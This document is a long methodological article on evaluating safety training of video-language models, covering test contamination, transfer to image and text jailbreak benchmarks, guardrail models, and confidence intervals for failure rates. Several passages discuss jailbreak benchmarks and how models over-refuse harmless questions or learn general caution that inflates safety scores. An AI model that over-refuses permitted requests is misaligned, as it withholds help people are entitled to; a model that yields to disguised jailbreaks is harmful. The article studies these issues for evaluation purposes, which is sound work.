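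Granite's small drop is only a weak reason to prefer it. The model detected only about half of the harmful public prompts, so it had less accuracy to lose. With 145 new prompts, the margin of error is also about 8 points, larger than the drop.

Qwen3Guard may have been trained on some of the public prompts, but the new prompts were also much harder. One public prompt asks openly for a script that hijacks a computer to mine cryptocurrency. In one of the new prompts, somebody who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a company's supplier database, which could be a genuine request. The ten models' combined error rate on prompts with this kind of business framing was 96.8%. Young wrote the new prompts to test such disguises and acknowledges that the results don't prove contamination.

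The public prompts also show that publication doesn't make an item easy. The ten models made errors on 56.9% of the jailbreaks collected from the internet in 2022 and 2023, but on only 9% to 28% of the prompts in the JailbreakBench categories. Both sets were public before the study.

Separating contamination from difficulty requires new items that are as hard as the published ones. The simplest method is to write one large pool of items, divide it at random and publish only half. MLCommons, an industry consortium, did something similar when it launched its text safety benchmark AILuminate in 2024, with a hidden official test and a separate practice set. If a later model scores 95% on the public half and 80% on the private half, difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap, provided both halves are large. Related videos and questions should stay in the same half, or the public half will reveal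 part of the private one.

For a test that is already fully public, the developer can write new items and run both sets on a model released before the test came out. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Public items (%) | New items (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released before the test | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| Released after the test | 95 | 75 | 20 |

The older model can't have trained on the published test, so its eight-point difference estimates how much harder the new items are. The other 12 points of the newer model's difference suggest that it benefited from the test's publication. It may have memorised particular items, or its developers may have trained it on similar questions after reading the test.

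### Choosing the remedies

Each remedy deals with some kinds of overlap and leaves others in place:

| Remedy | What it mainly prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Later models training on the test items | The videos may have been in pretraining data |
| Videos recorded after the model's release | Pretraining on the test footage | The questions may repeat those in training |
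| Generated videos | Pretraining on the exact clips | The clips may look artificial or resemble the generator's own training videos |
| Second question writer | Reliance on one writer's phrasing and blind spots | Two language models may share blind spots |
| Several judges | Reliance on one judge's taste | The judges may make the same mistakes |
| Human labels | Favouritism towards a related model | People disagree, get tired and cost more |

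A private test stays private only if the evaluator controls who receives its videos and questions. Running a model through its developer's online service sends all of them to that developer. If the model's parameters are public, the evaluator can run the test on its own machines instead. Otherwise, the evaluator needs an agreement that the developer won't store the items or train on them. Even if developers never see the test, they can still tune a model to it if they receive scores repeatedly.

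Videos recorded after the model's training data was collected are the strongest protection against pretraining overlap. People may upload footage years after filming it, so instead of relying on the upload date, the evaluator should look for evidence of when the event happened or film new clips. The model's release date is a safer cutoff than its announced training cutoff, because developers may add later data without changing the announcement. If the developer updates the model, the evaluator should use the date of the latest update.

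Replacing the items regularly makes scores harder to compare over time. LiveBench, a text benchmark that Young cites, updates its questions every month. With video, a new batch might also contain different phones, games or news events, any of which could lower a model's score. Running one unchanged older model on every batch would show how the difficulty varies.

Generated videos are useful for scenes that would be dangerous or illegal to film, and Liu and colleagues used them for Video-SafetyBench. They are less useful for claims about videos people record on their phones. A model might also learn to associate the generator's visual flaws with harm, so the harmless test videos should come from the same generator as the harmful ones.

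Using several judges helps most when their errors are independent. Three judges that are each wrong 10% of the time would then produce a wrong majority only 2.8% of the time. But language models share a lot of training text, and judges that read the same video description will all miss whatever it leaves out. The judges should come from different developers, and none should be closely related to the model that wrote the training answers. People who have watched the video can then label the answers the judges disagree on, plus a random sample of those they agree on.

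For a test like SafeVidBench, the best first step is to have people label a sample of the existing answers, because this needs no new videos, questions or model runs. The next step is to write new questions about the existing held-out videos. Collecting new footage costs the most, so it makes sense to compare the video IDs with known pretraining sets before paying for it.

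## Comparing scores at increasing distance from the training data

A model can pass one held-out test and fail another whose items differ more from its training data. Running the same model on several such tests gives a rough idea of how far its safe behaviour extends:

1. For each test, list what differs from the training data: the videos, the wording, the question types, the harms or the format (video, still image or text alone).
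2. Order the tests from the fewest differences to the most before running any of them. Once the scores are known, it is too easy to choose an order that makes them fall smoothly.
3. Run the model before and after safety training on every test, with the same instructions, frame sampling and judge.
4. Report both scores for each test as well as the gain.

The order of the tests will be approximate, because a test can be close to the training data in one respect and distant in another. A classifier like the one Kumar and colleagues used can measure how much two sets of text prompts differ, but it would separate videos from text perfectly whether or not the harms were similar.

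### SafeVid's results on six tests

Wang and colleagues tested their two trained models on SafeVidBench and five outside benchmarks. In this table, "failures removed" is the net reduction in unsafe answers as a share of the unsafe answers the model gave before training. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training.

| Test | Format and questions | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, before → after (%) | Failures removed | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before → after (%) | Failures removed |
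|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVidBench-Base | Video, generated questions | 53.99 → 96.38 | 92% | 77.03 → 95.87 | 82% |
| SafeVidBench-Challenge | Video, questions rewritten by people | 46.23 → 85.94 | 74% | 59.78 → 89.78 | 75% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Image with typed text, everyday questions | 42.02 → 74.31 | 56% | 68.23 → 81.93 | 43% |
| miniJailBreakV-28K | Image, jailbreaks | 30.36 → 51.07 | 30% | 66.07 → 91.79 | 76% |
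| HarmEval | Text only, everyday questions | 74.73 → 94.00 | 76% | 86.18 → 94.55 | 61% |
| StrongReject | Text only, jailbreaks | 0.96 → 22.68 | 22% | 77.32 → 99.68 | 99% |

Both models became safer on every test, including those without video. LLaVA's scores fall steadily over the first four rows, but it answered 94% of HarmEval's questions safely, even though HarmEval has no images. LLaVA's two worst results were on jailbreaks. Qwen did well on both sets of jailbreaks and worst on MM-SafetyBench.

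The StrongReject results show why a gain should be reported with the two scores it is calculated from. LLaVA and Qwen improved by similar amounts, 21.7 and 22.4 points, but after training LLaVA still gave unsafe answers to 242 of the 313 prompts, while Qwen gave one. A developer deciding whether to release LLaVA should care much more about the 242 failures than about the gain.

Final scores can mislead too. Qwen ended lower on Challenge than on Base, but it gained 30 points there against 19.

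### Why distance can't explain the differences alone

The starting level limits how many points a model can gain. LLaVA could have gained at most 25 points on HarmEval, against 99 on StrongReject. Measuring the share of failures removed helps, but it isn't neutral either. Another common measure is the odds, the number of safe answers for each unsafe one. On Base, LLaVA's odds rose from 1.17 to 26.6, a factor of about 23. On StrongReject, they rose from 3 safe answers against 310 unsafe ones to 71 against 242, a factor of about 30. By this measure, the training helped more on StrongReject, the more distant test, than on Base, though the StrongReject factor is very imprecise because it starts from only three safe answers.

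The results for MM-SafetyBench show the effect of starting level more directly. The benchmark presents its requests with a generated picture, with the key phrase typed as an image, or with both. LLaVA gained 10.8, 19.8 and 32.3 points on these three versions, yet ended between 69% and 74% on all of them. The gain was about three times as large with both images as with the generated picture alone, mostly because the model started lower, and the version with both is unlikely to be the closest to the training data.

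Difficulty also varies within a single format. VLBreakBench, an image benchmark, has a base set and a challenge set of jailbreaks. Training removed 76% of LLaVA's failures on the base set and 32% on the challenge set. This gap is as large as many of the gaps between video, image and text tests.

Scores can differ widely between tests even for models that never had SafeVid's training. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 89.5% on Base and 1.3% on StrongReject, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 87.8% and 99.7%. If Wang and colleagues had given Gemini 1.5 Pro this training, readers could easily have mistaken its low StrongReject score for a failure to generalise.

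The change from video to text may also be smaller than it looks. Wang and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen, so training mainly changed the language model, which processes every question, with or without a picture. Some transfer to images and text is therefore likely.

A crossed experiment can separate distance from difficulty. The developer trains one copy of a model on videos and another on still images, then runs both copies on a video test and an image test. Here are some invented gains, in points:

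| Training data | Gain on the video test | Gain on the image test |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 40 | 20 |
| Still images | 15 | 45 |

The average gain is 42.5 points when the training and test formats match and 17.5 when they differ, so changing the format reduces the gain by 25 points. Both averages include both tests, so a general difference in difficulty between the tests cancels out. The two copies also start from the same model, so their starting levels don't differ. The calculation would still be misleading if one copy came close to 100% and had little room left to gain.

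### More data and harder tests

Wang and colleagues also trained on different fractions of SafeVid-350K, from 0.3% (about 1,000 preference pairs) to the whole set. Safety on Base had already improved a lot with 10% to 20% of the data, while Challenge and MM-SafetyBench benefited more from the larger fractions. The researchers conclude that a moderate amount of data teaches basic refusals, but that resisting subtle questions and generalising to related material require more data.

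That is plausible, and it would matter to a developer who stops collecting data when the score levels off on a test close to the training data. But part of the pattern is probably a ceiling effect. LLaVA finished at 96% on Base, so its curve had to flatten. It finished at 86% on Challenge and 74% on MM-SafetyBench, so it still had room to rise on both.

It is also unclear whether the larger fractions added many new videos. With about 28 pairs per video, a random 10% of the pairs would still include about 95% of the videos. If Wang and colleagues drew the fractions that way, going from 10% to 100% added many questions but few videos, and the result would be little evidence of whether training on more videos helps a model with unfamiliar ones.

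If the smaller runs went through their data once, as the main models did, a model trained on a tenth of the data also received a tenth of the updates. Two extra runs would help separate the effects of training length, number of pairs and range of footage. One would use 10% of the pairs for ten passes, which matches the number of updates in the full run. The other would use every question about 10% of the videos, which matches the number of pairs in the 10% run but changes the range of footage.

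### VideoSafety-R1 on still images

Sun and colleagues trained VideoLLaMA3-2B on their own videos and tested it on three image benchmarks. One, which they call MMBench, appears to be MM-SafetyBench, since it has the same 13 categories. Another, FigStep, puts the harmful request into the image as typed text.

| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions about harmful videos | 18.4 | 89.5 | 87% |
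| MM-SafetyBench | 30.1 | 89.2 | 85% |
| VLGuard | 42.4 | 86.7 | 77% |
| FigStep | 65.2 | 80.2 | 43% |

The fully trained model was almost as safe on MM-SafetyBench, an image benchmark, as on the video test. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model scored 83.1% on the video test but only 40.3% on MM-SafetyBench. The remaining training raised the video score by 6.4 points and the MM-SafetyBench score by 48.9.

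This is the best evidence in either study for testing at more than one distance from the training data. Both versions do well on the video test, and one is only slightly better than the other. A developer short of time might reasonably have stopped after fine-tuning, and would then have released a model that gave unsafe answers to 60% of the image items.

Sun and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with the improvement, and it may well be the main cause. However, the fine-tuning stage used only 6,000 of the 46,000 training items. The next stage used 15,000 to teach the model to reason about the video and the question before answering, and reinforcement learning used the other 25,000. Either the written reasoning or the extra data could account for some of the 48.9 points. Fine-tuning a model on all 46,000 items, with the same reasoning but no reinforcement learning, would show how much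 of the improvement came from those two factors.

The training raised over-refusal on harmless video questions, so general caution could also explain some of the gain. The image results don't include an over-refusal rate.

### Guardrail models and unseen policies

Guardrail models for video label the footage itself, so their errors are easier to count, because each video either breaks a rule or doesn't. In *SAFEWATCH*, Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024) trained InternVL2-8B to read a list of written safety policies and report which ones a video violates. They trained it on six broad categories, such as sexual content and violence, then tested the resulting model, also called SafeWatch, on three policies not in the training data: child safety, firearms and road accidents.

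SafeWatch's average accuracy was 82.7% on the three new policies and 72.6% on real videos from the six familiar categories. It probably scored higher on the new policies because those tests were easier. The untrained model also did slightly better on them (31.6% against 29.1%).

This table gives the share of violating videos that each model flagged and its average precision, because the accuracy figures don't show what the training changed. Average precision is high when a model scores violating videos higher than harmless ones, and it doesn't depend on the cut-off used for flagging.

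| Unseen policy | Violations flagged before (%) | Violations flagged after (%) | Average precision before (%) | Average precision after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 2.2 | 81.5 | 86.5 | 92.9 |
| Firearms | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Road accidents | 0.0 | 94.6 | 93.0 | 100.0 |

Before training, the model flagged almost nothing, but on firearms it already ranked the violating videos above the others almost perfectly. Training made it flag them but did not improve the ranking, so for that policy the model seems to have learned to act on a distinction it could already make. On child safety and road accidents, the ranking improved by about seven points, so the model probably learned to recognise some violations better as well.

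The tests are small. The published percentages are consistent with about 31 firearms videos, 22 of them violations, and about 67 road accident videos, 56 of them violations. That leaves about 9 harmless firearms videos and 11 harmless road accident videos, too few to show whether the model now flags harmless videos too often. The child safety test is the most informative of the three, with about 165 videos. About 15% of the videos SafeWatch flagged in that test were harmless.

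The new policies also overlap with SafeWatch's training policies, which already cover shootings, weapon trafficking and child abuse. The model receives the text of the new policy along with each video, so the test measures how well it applies a written rule, which is an easier task than a chatbot faces without one.

### Detecting more harm by flagging more of everything

In *SAFELENS*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) trained a faster guardrail on part of SafeWatch's training data. Many of the labels looked wrong, so they estimated how each training video affected the model's errors on a validation set of real videos. They removed the videos that seemed to increase those errors and kept about 48,000. Their system first classifies a video quickly from the model's internal vectors and writes out its reasoning only when that classification is uncertain.

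The test set consists of AI-generated videos. The next table compares the untrained Qwen3-VL-2B, the same model after ordinary fine-tuning, and the full SafeLens system built on it. "Harm recognised" is the share of violating videos that the model put in the right category, averaged over six categories.

| Model | Real videos: harm recognised (%) | Real videos: harmless flagged (%) | Generated videos: harm recognised (%) | Generated videos: harmless flagged (%) |
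|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.1 | 5.1 | 28.9 | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 76.2 | 45.9 | 69.1 | 55.0 |
| SafeLens | 82.6 | 15.4 | 76.2 | 20.5 |

The model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 76% on harmful real videos and 69% on harmful generated ones, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless generated videos. Much of its apparent recognition of harm is therefore a general tendency to flag, and its scores on harmful videos alone overstate how well it generalises. SafeLens recognised more harm with far fewer false alarms, so better detection doesn't have to come with this many false alarms. On generated videos, though, its false alarms were still about five times as common as the untrained model's.

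SafeLens scores about six points lower on the generated test videos than on the real ones, but this drop doesn't isolate the effect of moving to a new kind of video. Nahin and colleagues used the real videos to choose the training data, which probably raises the scores on them. Chen and colleagues included generated videos in the original training set, so some may remain in the filtered one. They also made some of the generated videos from captions or screenshots of the real ones. The generated test videos last about 6 seconds and the real ones about 60. The published SafeLens scores also use different settings for when the model writes out its reasoning. With reasoning on every video, average accuracy over the six harm categories and the harmless videos fell from 81.9% to 76.7%.

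### A rule, general caution or familiar wording

A high score on a distant test has at least three possible explanations. The training may have taught a rule that applies widely, it may have made the model more cautious about everything, or the distant test may share surface features with the training data, such as openly harmful words. These invented results on a distant test show how to tell them apart:

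| What the model learned | Harmful, familiar wording: safe answers | Harmful, new wording: safe answers | Harmless, new wording: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transferable rule | 90% | 86% | 5% |
| General caution | 92% | 90% | 40% |
| Surface features | 90% | 45% | 5% |

Harmful questions with familiar wording, which are the easiest to collect, hardly separate the three. Real models will usually show a mixture.

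LLaVA's results look most like the bottom row. It answered 94% of HarmEval's plainly worded questions safely but only 23% of StrongReject's jailbreaks, though both consist of text. It may have learned to respond to obvious signs of harm, or it may have learned the right rule but often fail to recognise harmful requests when they are disguised.

Qwen did well on both, which could mean that it learned a transferable rule or that it became more cautious in general. Its answers to harmless questions would show which, but the helpfulness rates that Wang and colleagues report probably don't measure this. They describe the rate as the share of useful, harmless answers to harmless questions, but it appears to be the share of safe answers that the judge also found helpful. For example, before training, LLaVA gave 3 safe answers on StrongReject, and its helpfulness rate was 66.67%, or two out of three.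 The other rates for the two trained models fit the same pattern.

On that reading, 309 of Qwen's 312 safe answers on StrongReject were helpful after training, compared with 208 of 242 before. This is good evidence that the trained model did more than refuse curtly, and it matches the training data, which favoured explanations and safer alternatives. It doesn't show whether the model over-refuses, because a model that lectured people about harmless questions could get the same rate.

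Scores on general video tests fell too little for any of these models to be refusing every question. On MMBench-Video, a set of ordinary questions about videos, Qwen's average scores fell by 3% for perception and 5% for reasoning. LLaVA's perception score rose, while its reasoning score fell by 13%. VideoSafety-R1 lost less than one percentage point on each of four video understanding tests. But ordinary questions about videos rarely come close to a harmful topic, and an overcautious model would be most likely to refuse those that do.

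How safely a model answers before SafeVid training probably also affects how well that training transfers. Qwen already answered 77% of StrongReject safely, so SafeVid's data may have strengthened behaviour it had learned earlier. LLaVA had almost no such behaviour to strengthen. If so, Qwen's 99.7% is partly a result of its earlier training, and a developer who used SafeVid-350K on a different model could not count on the same transfer.

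Adding harmless questions to the outside tests would be the easiest way to check whether general caution explains the scores. For StrongReject, someone could write a harmless version of each of the 313 jailbreaks, keeping the same story or role-play, and run both models on these versions before and after training. If Qwen refused barely more of them after training, general caution would be a poor explanation for its score.

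## Calculating what a held-out score guarantees

A held-out score supports an exact guarantee only if the evaluator draws test items independently from some distribution of harmful requests and the developer fixes the model without using those items. The share of unsafe answers on the test then gives an interval for the failure rate, which is the share of unsafe answers the model would give across the whole distribution. A clean split between training and test data helps keep the model independent of the test items, but it doesn't make the items independent of one another or make them resemble what users will ask.

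### The interval around 96.38%

LLaVA-NeXT-Video's score of 96.38% on SafeVidBench-Base after safety training means 1,330 safe answers and 50 unsafe ones, a failure rate *p* of 3.62%. Another 1,380 questions from the same process would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance variation:

$$
SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0362 \times 0.9638}{1380}} \approx 0.50 \text{ percentage points}
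$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, or about one percentage point here, so it runs from 2.6% to 4.6%. The "95%" means that if evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true failure rate.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating test questions as a sample from a much larger population of unseen questions. For SafeVidBench-Base, that population is the questions that Wang and colleagues could have generated with the same process and the same mix of scenes and harms, so the interval doesn't cover harmful questions about videos in general. The failure rate on the rewritten questions in the Challenge set was 14.1%, far outside the interval.

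The formula uses a normal approximation, which works well with 50 failures but badly with very few. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For example, the trained LLaVA gave 4 unsafe answers to the 60 Base questions about extreme threats. The approximation gives an interval of 0.4% to 13.0%, while the exact Clopper–Pearson method gives 1.8% to 16.2%. The exact interval excludes a higher failure rate only if the chance of 4 or fewer unsafe answers at that rate is below 2.5%, and a lower rate only if the chance of 4 or more is below 2.5%. For all 1,380 questions, the exact interval is 2.7% to 4.7%, and the choice of method makes little difference.

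An interval for the difference between two models' scores gives a better comparison than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. The trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed 57 questions on Base, 7 more than LLaVA, a difference of 0.5 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives an interval for the difference of −0.9 to 1.9 points. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because a question that both fail is no evidence of which is safer. If they shared 40 failures, LLaVA alone would have failed 10 questions and Qwen alone 17. The interval would then narrow to −0.2 to 1.2 points, which still includes zero.

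*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses the same idea to decide whether a new version of an AI agent is better than the old one. Its method puts separate bounds on how often the two versions get different results and how often the new one wins when they do. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for these calculations, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

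### Several questions about one video

Questions that share a video provide less information than independent ones. Survey statisticians measure the loss with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) discusses for language model benchmarks:

$$
D = 1 + (m-1)\,r
$$

Here *m* is the number of questions per video, and *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of two questions about the same video. Dividing the number of questions by *D* gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative, and the interval widens by a factor of the square root of *D*.

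With *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8 and the interval is about 1.7 times as wide. Even a correlation of 0.2 has a large effect when failures are rare. If a model fails 3.62% of questions overall and has already failed one about a video, its chance of failing another about the same video is 3.62% + 0.2 × 96.38%, or about 23%.

The number of videos in SafeVidBench is unknown, so the table shows several possibilities for the 50 failures on Base, all with *r* = 0.2.

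| Test videos | Questions per video | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,380 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,380 | ±0.99 |
| 690 | 2 | 1.2 | 1,150 | ±1.08 |
| 138 | 10 | 2.8 | 493 | ±1.65 |
| 30 | 46 | 10.0 | 138 | ±3.12 |

The last row is probably too optimistic. According to *GYROval*, the usual minimum for estimating clustered errors reliably is about 50 clusters, and 30 videos is well short of that.

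An evaluator with the result for every item doesn't have to guess *r*. Miller gives a formula that works for any pattern of failures, and it amounts to four steps:

1. For each video, subtract the expected number of failures from the actual number.
2. Square the differences and add them up.
3. Take the square root and divide by the total number of questions, which gives the clustered standard error.
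4. Multiply by 1.96 for the 95% margin.

Suppose a model fails 50 questions on a test of 138 videos with ten questions each, so it scores 96.38%. The margin of error on that score depends on how the failures are spread across the videos. If they fall on 50 different videos, the margin is ±0.8 points. If the model fails all ten questions about each of five videos and none of the others, the margin is ±3.1 points.

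The correction is often substantial on language benchmarks. Miller's clustered standard errors were 1.1 times the ordinary ones on RACE-H and 3.05 times on DROP, both reading tests. On MGSM, which repeats each mathematics problem in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. The 0.2 in the table is therefore not extreme, although safety failures may cluster differently from arithmetic mistakes.

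The natural clusters are the groups that the developer used to split the data, which may be larger than a single video. If the test contains two uploads of the same event, or a question and its rewrite, their outcomes will also be correlated. Questions may need their own clusters if the same request appears with many videos.

Repeated answers need similar treatment. Most models choose their words partly at random, so an evaluator might ask each question five times. On SafeVidBench-Base, this gives 6,900 answers but still only 1,380 questions. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question before calculating the standard error. Repetition reduces the random variation in a model's answers, but not the variation that comes from which questions the test happens to contain.

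### Duplicates that the checks missed

Suppose that a share *d* of the test items also appear in the training data, and that the model answers all of those safely because it remembers them. Every failure then falls on the remaining items, so the failure rate on new items is

$$
p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p}{1-d}
$$

| Share of duplicated items | New items on the test | Failures | Failure rate on new items |
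|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,380 | 50 | 3.62% |
| 5% | 1,311 | 50 | 3.81% |
| 20% | 1,104 | 50 | 4.53% |
| 50% | 690 | 50 | 7.25% |

A few missed copies therefore have little effect on the failure rate. If 40 of 1,000 test videos have copies in the training data, and an evaluator finds and removes the copies of 24, then 1.6% of the test videos are still duplicated there. A failure rate of 3.62% would rise only to 3.68%. In the AICrowd building dataset, about 93% of the test images had duplicates in the training data, and overlap on that scale could raise the rate from 3.62% to 54%.

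The correction assumes the worst case, in which the model never fails on items it has trained on. If it fails on them as often as on new items, no correction is needed, and the right correction usually lies between these extremes. An evaluator who knows which items are duplicates should drop them and recalculate. The formula is for copies that the search probably missed, whose number the evaluator estimates from the search's success rate on known copies.

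### Answers that the judge missed

The accuracy of the failure rate also depends on the accuracy of the labels. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o, the judge that Wang and colleagues used, with human labels on Video-SafetyBench. GPT-4o marked 19.7% of the safe answers as unsafe and 3.9% of the unsafe answers as safe. Those rates can't apply to SafeVidBench, because even a perfectly safe model would then score only about 80%. A judge's error rates depend on the instructions and answers it receives, so each test needs its own check against human labels.

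Suppose people check the judge's verdicts on the 1,380 answers. They read all 50 answers that the judge labelled unsafe and agree with every verdict. They also read a random 300 of the 1,330 it labelled safe and find that 6 of them, or 2%, are unsafe. If the same share of all 1,330 is unsafe, the judge missed about 27 failures, and the failure rate is 5.6% instead of 3.6%.

The sample of 300 leaves a lot of uncertainty. The exact interval for 6 out of 300 is 0.7% to 4.3%, or between 10 and 57 missed failures. The total number of failures could therefore be between 60 and 107, a failure rate of 4.3% to 7.8%. That range is wider than the interval from the sampling of questions, so labelling more answers would improve this estimate more than writing new questions would.

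### Choosing the best of many models

If a developer tests many versions of a model and releases the one with the best score, part of that score is luck. Suppose 20 versions all have a true failure rate of 4% and their chance errors are independent. The lowest measured failure rate among them will average about 3.0% on a test of 1,380 items and about 1.7% on a test of 200 items. In practice, versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, which makes this bias smaller.

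If the developer fixes all 20 versions before running the test, the correction for several bounds works here too. Dividing the 5% by 20 means each upper bound must hold with 99.75% confidence, which makes the margin about 1.7 times as wide.

The correction fails if the developer looks at each score before building the next version, because the scores then influence what the developer builds. For example, a developer might notice that a version fails on laboratory videos and add more laboratory examples to the training data. The test scores have then influenced the new version, even though its training data contains no test items.

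*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduces a method for using one held-out set many times. The algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the developer and the test:

1. The developer submits a model, and the algorithm calculates its average score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two averages are close, the algorithm returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out items.
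3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out average with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The noise also affects the comparison with the threshold, so the developer can't work out individual items by submitting slightly different models. With enough held-out items, the answers stay accurate with high probability even when each model depends on earlier answers.

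The method has limited use for safety training. A model that has memorised many training items will often score much higher on them than on the held-out items, so nearly every submission uses up some of the budget. The accuracy guarantee can also be loose. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives an error bound for Thresholdout that is always at least the threshold divided by the square root of the permitted chance of failure. With a threshold of one point and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is at least 4.5 points however many items the test has, which is too wide to distinguish a safety rate of 96% from one of 93%.

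A separate set for the final run is simpler for most developers. Wang and colleagues used SafeVidBench to test models trained on different fractions of SafeVid-350K, but they report their main results for the full dataset. The bias is probably small unless they also used the test to choose other settings.

### When the test finds no failures

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this warning to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If *n* independent items produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. When *n* is large, this bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

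*Risk Awareness Injection* reports such a result: 0.00% for Qwen3-VL-8B on Video-SafetyBench's openly harmful questions. The method adjusts the model's internal vectors while the model runs, without any safety training. The bound depends on the number of questions, and the published numbers conflict. *Risk Awareness Injection* gives the benchmark's size as 4,590 pairs of videos and questions, but the benchmark, built by Liu and colleagues, has 2,264 pairs, of which 1,132 are openly harmful.

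The category results support the smaller number. Without the defence, Qwen3-VL-8B failed on 1.04% of the questions about violent crime, which is 1 in 96, and the benchmark has 96 openly harmful questions in that category. Most of the model's other undefended results also fit the benchmark's category sizes. With 1,132 questions, the upper bound is 3/1,132, or about 0.27%, which would mean about 2,700 unsafe answers per million such requests.

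Even 0.27% is too generous to the defence, because the result doesn't meet the conditions for the rule:

- The method uses a list of risk words drawn from safety datasets that include Video-SafetyBench, so its design is not independent of the test.
- An answer counts as safe if it contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot", even if harmful details follow.
- Without any defence, the model had no failures on questions seeking specialised advice. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, other models failed 73.7% of those on average, so the two evaluations were probably measuring different things.

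If the labelling missed half of all unsafe answers, the bound would double to 0.53%.

The number of independent units matters as much here as it does for the standard error. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false alarms across 20 independent components, which could also be divided into 54 more detailed cases. It bases its main claim on the 20 components, which give an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Using the 54 cases would have given a bound of 5.4%.

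How much a clean result should change someone's mind depends on the failure rates they are trying to tell apart. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the chance of a clean result under a high and a low failure rate. Applied to 1,132 questions, the calculation gives these results:

| Failure rates compared | Chance of no failures at the higher rate | Chance at the lower rate | Support for the lower rate |
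|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.001% | 0.34% | About 300 to 1 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 32% | 57% | Less than 2 to 1 |

A test of this size can therefore provide strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost none against 0.1%. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% would take 2,995 independent questions without a failure. For a harm as serious as building a weapon, a developer may want a bound of one in a million, which would take about 3 million such questions.

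### When users ask about something else

All these intervals apply to the distribution that the test items came from. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that the standard bound on a model's error no longer holds when the model is applied to data from a different distribution. Domain adaptation, the study of how models trained on one kind of data perform on another, has a bound for this case. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) credits it to Ben-David and colleagues, who proved a version in 2007.

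Let *S* be the distribution of test requests, *T* the distribution of users' requests, and *h* a model that sorts requests into two classes, such as "answer" and "decline". If *R*<sub>S</sub>(*h*) and *R*<sub>T</sub>(*h*) are its error rates on the two distributions, then

$$
R_T(h) \;\le\; R_S(h) + d(S,T) + \lambda
$$

- *d*(*S*, *T*) is the divergence between the distributions. For any two models of the same kind, it compares how often they disagree on test requests with how often they disagree on users' requests. The divergence is the largest difference that any pair of models can produce. (Some versions define it as twice this amount and halve it in the bound.)
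- λ is the lowest total error, on test requests plus users' requests, that any single model of this kind could achieve.

To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the model that achieves λ. On users' requests, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on users' requests at most *d* more often than on test requests. On test requests, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most *R*<sub>S</sub>(*h*) + *R*<sub>S</sub>(*h*\*) of the time. Adding these together gives the bound.

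If the test error is 3.6%, the divergence is 10 points and λ is 2%, the error on users' requests is at most 15.6%. But the divergence and λ are hard to obtain. Calculating λ requires knowing the correct decisions for users' requests, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating it usually takes at least some labelled data from the new distribution. A developer who has such data can measure the model's failure rate on it directly and doesn't need the bound.

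The divergence is usually too large to be useful. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) describes estimating a closely related quantity by training a classifier to tell the two distributions apart. If the classifier misclassifies 5% of the items from each distribution, the divergence is about 90 points, and the bound allows the model to fail almost every time. Kumar and colleagues' classifier separated training prompts from benchmark prompts almost perfectly, possibly because of grammar alone. Such harmless differences raise the divergence as much as any others, so a useless bound is not evidence that the model generalises badly.

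The theory also assumes a classifier with a correct label for every input. A video model writes whole answers, and two refusals can differ in how much they reveal. Labelling each answer "safe" or "unsafe" allows the theory to be applied, but does not make the divergence or λ easier to measure.

A cruder bound is often more practical. Suppose a developer samples real requests and finds that 90% are of the kinds in the test, in similar proportions, while the failure rate on the other 10% is unknown. If the model fails on 3.62% of the familiar kinds, its overall failure rate lies between 3.3%, if it never fails on the rest, and 13.3%, if it always does. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unfamiliar 10%, so the next test questions should be drawn from those requests.

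### People who search for failures

A failure rate is an average over randomly drawn requests, but a person who wants a harmful answer chooses requests that might work and keeps trying. If a model fails 3.62% of the time, someone who asks it 20 independent questions like those in SafeVidBench-Base has a 52% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. This calculation assumes that the person doesn't use earlier answers to choose later questions.

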